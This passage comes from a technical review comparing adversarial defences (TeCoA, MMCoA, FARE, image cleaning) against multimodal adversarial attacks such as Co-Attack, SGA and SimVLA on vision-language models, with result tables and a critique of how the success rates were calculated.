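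| Training | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | TinyImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.56 / 39.72 | 62.28 / 9.17 | 59.46 / 0.46 | 63.05 / 13.47 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 97.01 / 58.48 | 85.21 / 12.49 | 78.96 / 1.00 | 59.02 / 17.70 |
| TeCoA | 95.88 / 85.58 | 80.01 / 48.13 | 66.25 / 17.94 | 51.67 / 15.42 |
| MMCoA | 96.17 / 87.96 | 81.51 / 60.40 | 76.11 / 22.88 | 53.76 / 22.66 |

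MMCoA scores highest throughout, beating TeCoA by 2 to 12 points. In the last column, TeCoA gains less than two points over no defence, loses 11 points of clean accuracy, and does worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

Co-Attack isn't always the strongest attack on these classifiers. On CIFAR10, it leaves the undefended model with 39.72% accuracy, while separate image and word attacks reduce accuracy to 11.65%. The separate image attack uses the correct class sentence, while Co-Attack's image objective does not. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, Co-Attack is stronger.

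The retrieval test is closer to the setting of the set-level attacks. Zhou and colleagues took models trained on ImageNet and ran Co-Attack on MSCOCO with 10 steps and a pixel limit of 2/255. These are the remaining recalls in percent, so higher numbers mean a better defence:

| Training | TR R@1 | TR R@10 | IR R@1 | IR R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.94 | 15.42 | 1.73 | 7.99 |
| TeCoA | 10.94 | 35.76 | 7.40 | 26.33 |
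| MMCoA | 13.22 | 39.12 | 7.39 | 26.55 |

Both defences help, but recall under attack stays very low. Zhou and colleagues do not report recall without an attack, so the share of correct results that the attack removes is unknown. If MMCoA found the right image for about a third of captions without an attack, as undefended CLIP-ViT does, the attack would remove more than three quarters of those correct results.

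MMCoA only ties with TeCoA in image retrieval, where training on altered texts should help most because the query is a caption. Learning to handle a new word in "This is a photo of a dog" apparently doesn't prepare a model for a new word in a full caption.

By default, Zhou and colleagues compute these attacks on each defended model, so the attacks are adapted to the defence in a basic sense. But the attacks use one caption per image, and Zhou and colleagues cite SGA without testing it.

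### Transferred attacks on TeCoA and FARE

*On Success and Simplicity* does test SGA and its successors on defended encoders. It builds the examples on ALBEF from Flickr30K, with limits of 2/255 and one word, and transfers them to TeCoA and FARE. These are the reported R@1 success rates, with text retrieval first, next to those for undefended CLIP-ViT:

| Attack | CLIP-ViT, undefended | TeCoA | FARE |
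|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 32.39 / 44.07 | 58.00 / 70.60 | 41.60 / 61.76 |
| DRA | 36.69 / 47.97 | 53.70 / 66.46 | 38.20 / 58.34 |
| SA-AET | 37.81 / 50.48 | 53.10 / 66.52 | 38.60 / 59.02 |
| SimVLA | 52.52 / 60.24 | 64.60 / 75.32 | 52.20 / 68.36 |

Taken at face value, the results show that adversarial training makes the model easier to attack. SGA's success rate in text retrieval rises from 32.39% to 58.00% on TeCoA.

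However, the rates almost certainly have different denominators, as they do in the two founding papers. The rates for undefended CLIP-ViT count only queries that the model got right before the attack. The rates for TeCoA and FARE are all whole multiples of 0.1% in text retrieval and 0.02% in image retrieval, which suggests that they were calculated over all 1,000 images and all 5,000 captions, respectively.

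The rates for the defended models most likely include every query that fails after the attack, even if it also failed before. Undefended CLIP-ViT gets 815 of the 1,000 images right before the attack. If SGA breaks 32.39% of those, about 45% of all images fail afterwards, compared with 41.6% for FARE and 58.0% for TeCoA. For SimVLA, the corresponding figures are about 61%, 52.2% and 64.6%. If so, FARE would help somewhat, but TeCoA would still do worse than no defence, possibly because its clean retrieval is poor.

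Even this comparison is rough, because *On Success and Simplicity* doesn't give the defended encoders' clean recall, their size, or the pixel limit used in their training. Running the unaltered images and captions through the encoders would show how many of the failures the attacks cause.

The ranking of the attacks is more reliable, since all four are tested on the same models and scored with the same denominator. SimVLA leads on both encoders. DRA and SA-AET, which choose words by the same rule but perturb images differently, stay within 0.7 points of each other on all eight measures, whereas on undefended CLIP-ViT, SA-AET leads DRA by 2.5 points in image retrieval. This would be expected if the defended encoders resist the pixel changes and most of the remaining effect comes from the words, but confirming it would require testing the image and text changes separately.

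These attacks use ALBEF, an undefended model, as the surrogate, so they aren't adapted to the defence. This is realistic for an attacker who knows nothing about the target, but it can't show how well TeCoA or FARE would resist SGA run on a defended encoder.

### Defences applied at test time

The same paper tests two ways of cleaning an image before it reaches the model: JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels. Neither protects CLIP-ViT much against adversarial examples made on ALBEF. In text retrieval, SGA's success rate rises from 32.39% to 32.64% with JPEG and 33.01% with fewer brightness levels, while SimVLA's falls from 52.52% to 49.69% and 50.67%, respectively. In image retrieval, both attacks succeed slightly more often after cleaning.

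*On Success and Simplicity* infers that defences against pixel changes work poorly on vision-language models. But pixel changes contribute little to these attacks on CLIP-ViT, so cleaning the images could remove little of the attacks' effect. TCL would be a fairer test, because SGA's pixel changes alone fool it on about a fifth of text-retrieval queries.

CoDefend, a defence for chat models described in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), trains a denoiser to restore the image and adds an optimized prefix to the prompt. Its tests cover captioning and questions about images, where it reportedly also works against attacks it wasn't trained on. But restoring the image does not identify which word of a caption an attacker has replaced.

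Work on training defences still concentrates on images. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the text encoder's responses to limit how far an image's embedding may drift from the pretrained one. Waseda, Tejero-de-Pablos and Echizen (2024), in *Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships*, criticize the focus on image classification and propose training on both altered images and altered texts, allowing for several captions that fit one image. These one-to-many pairings are closer to what SGA exploits than MMCoA's class sentences are. A direct test would run SGA on the defended model itself and report recall for clean pairs, altered images alone, altered captions alone and both together.
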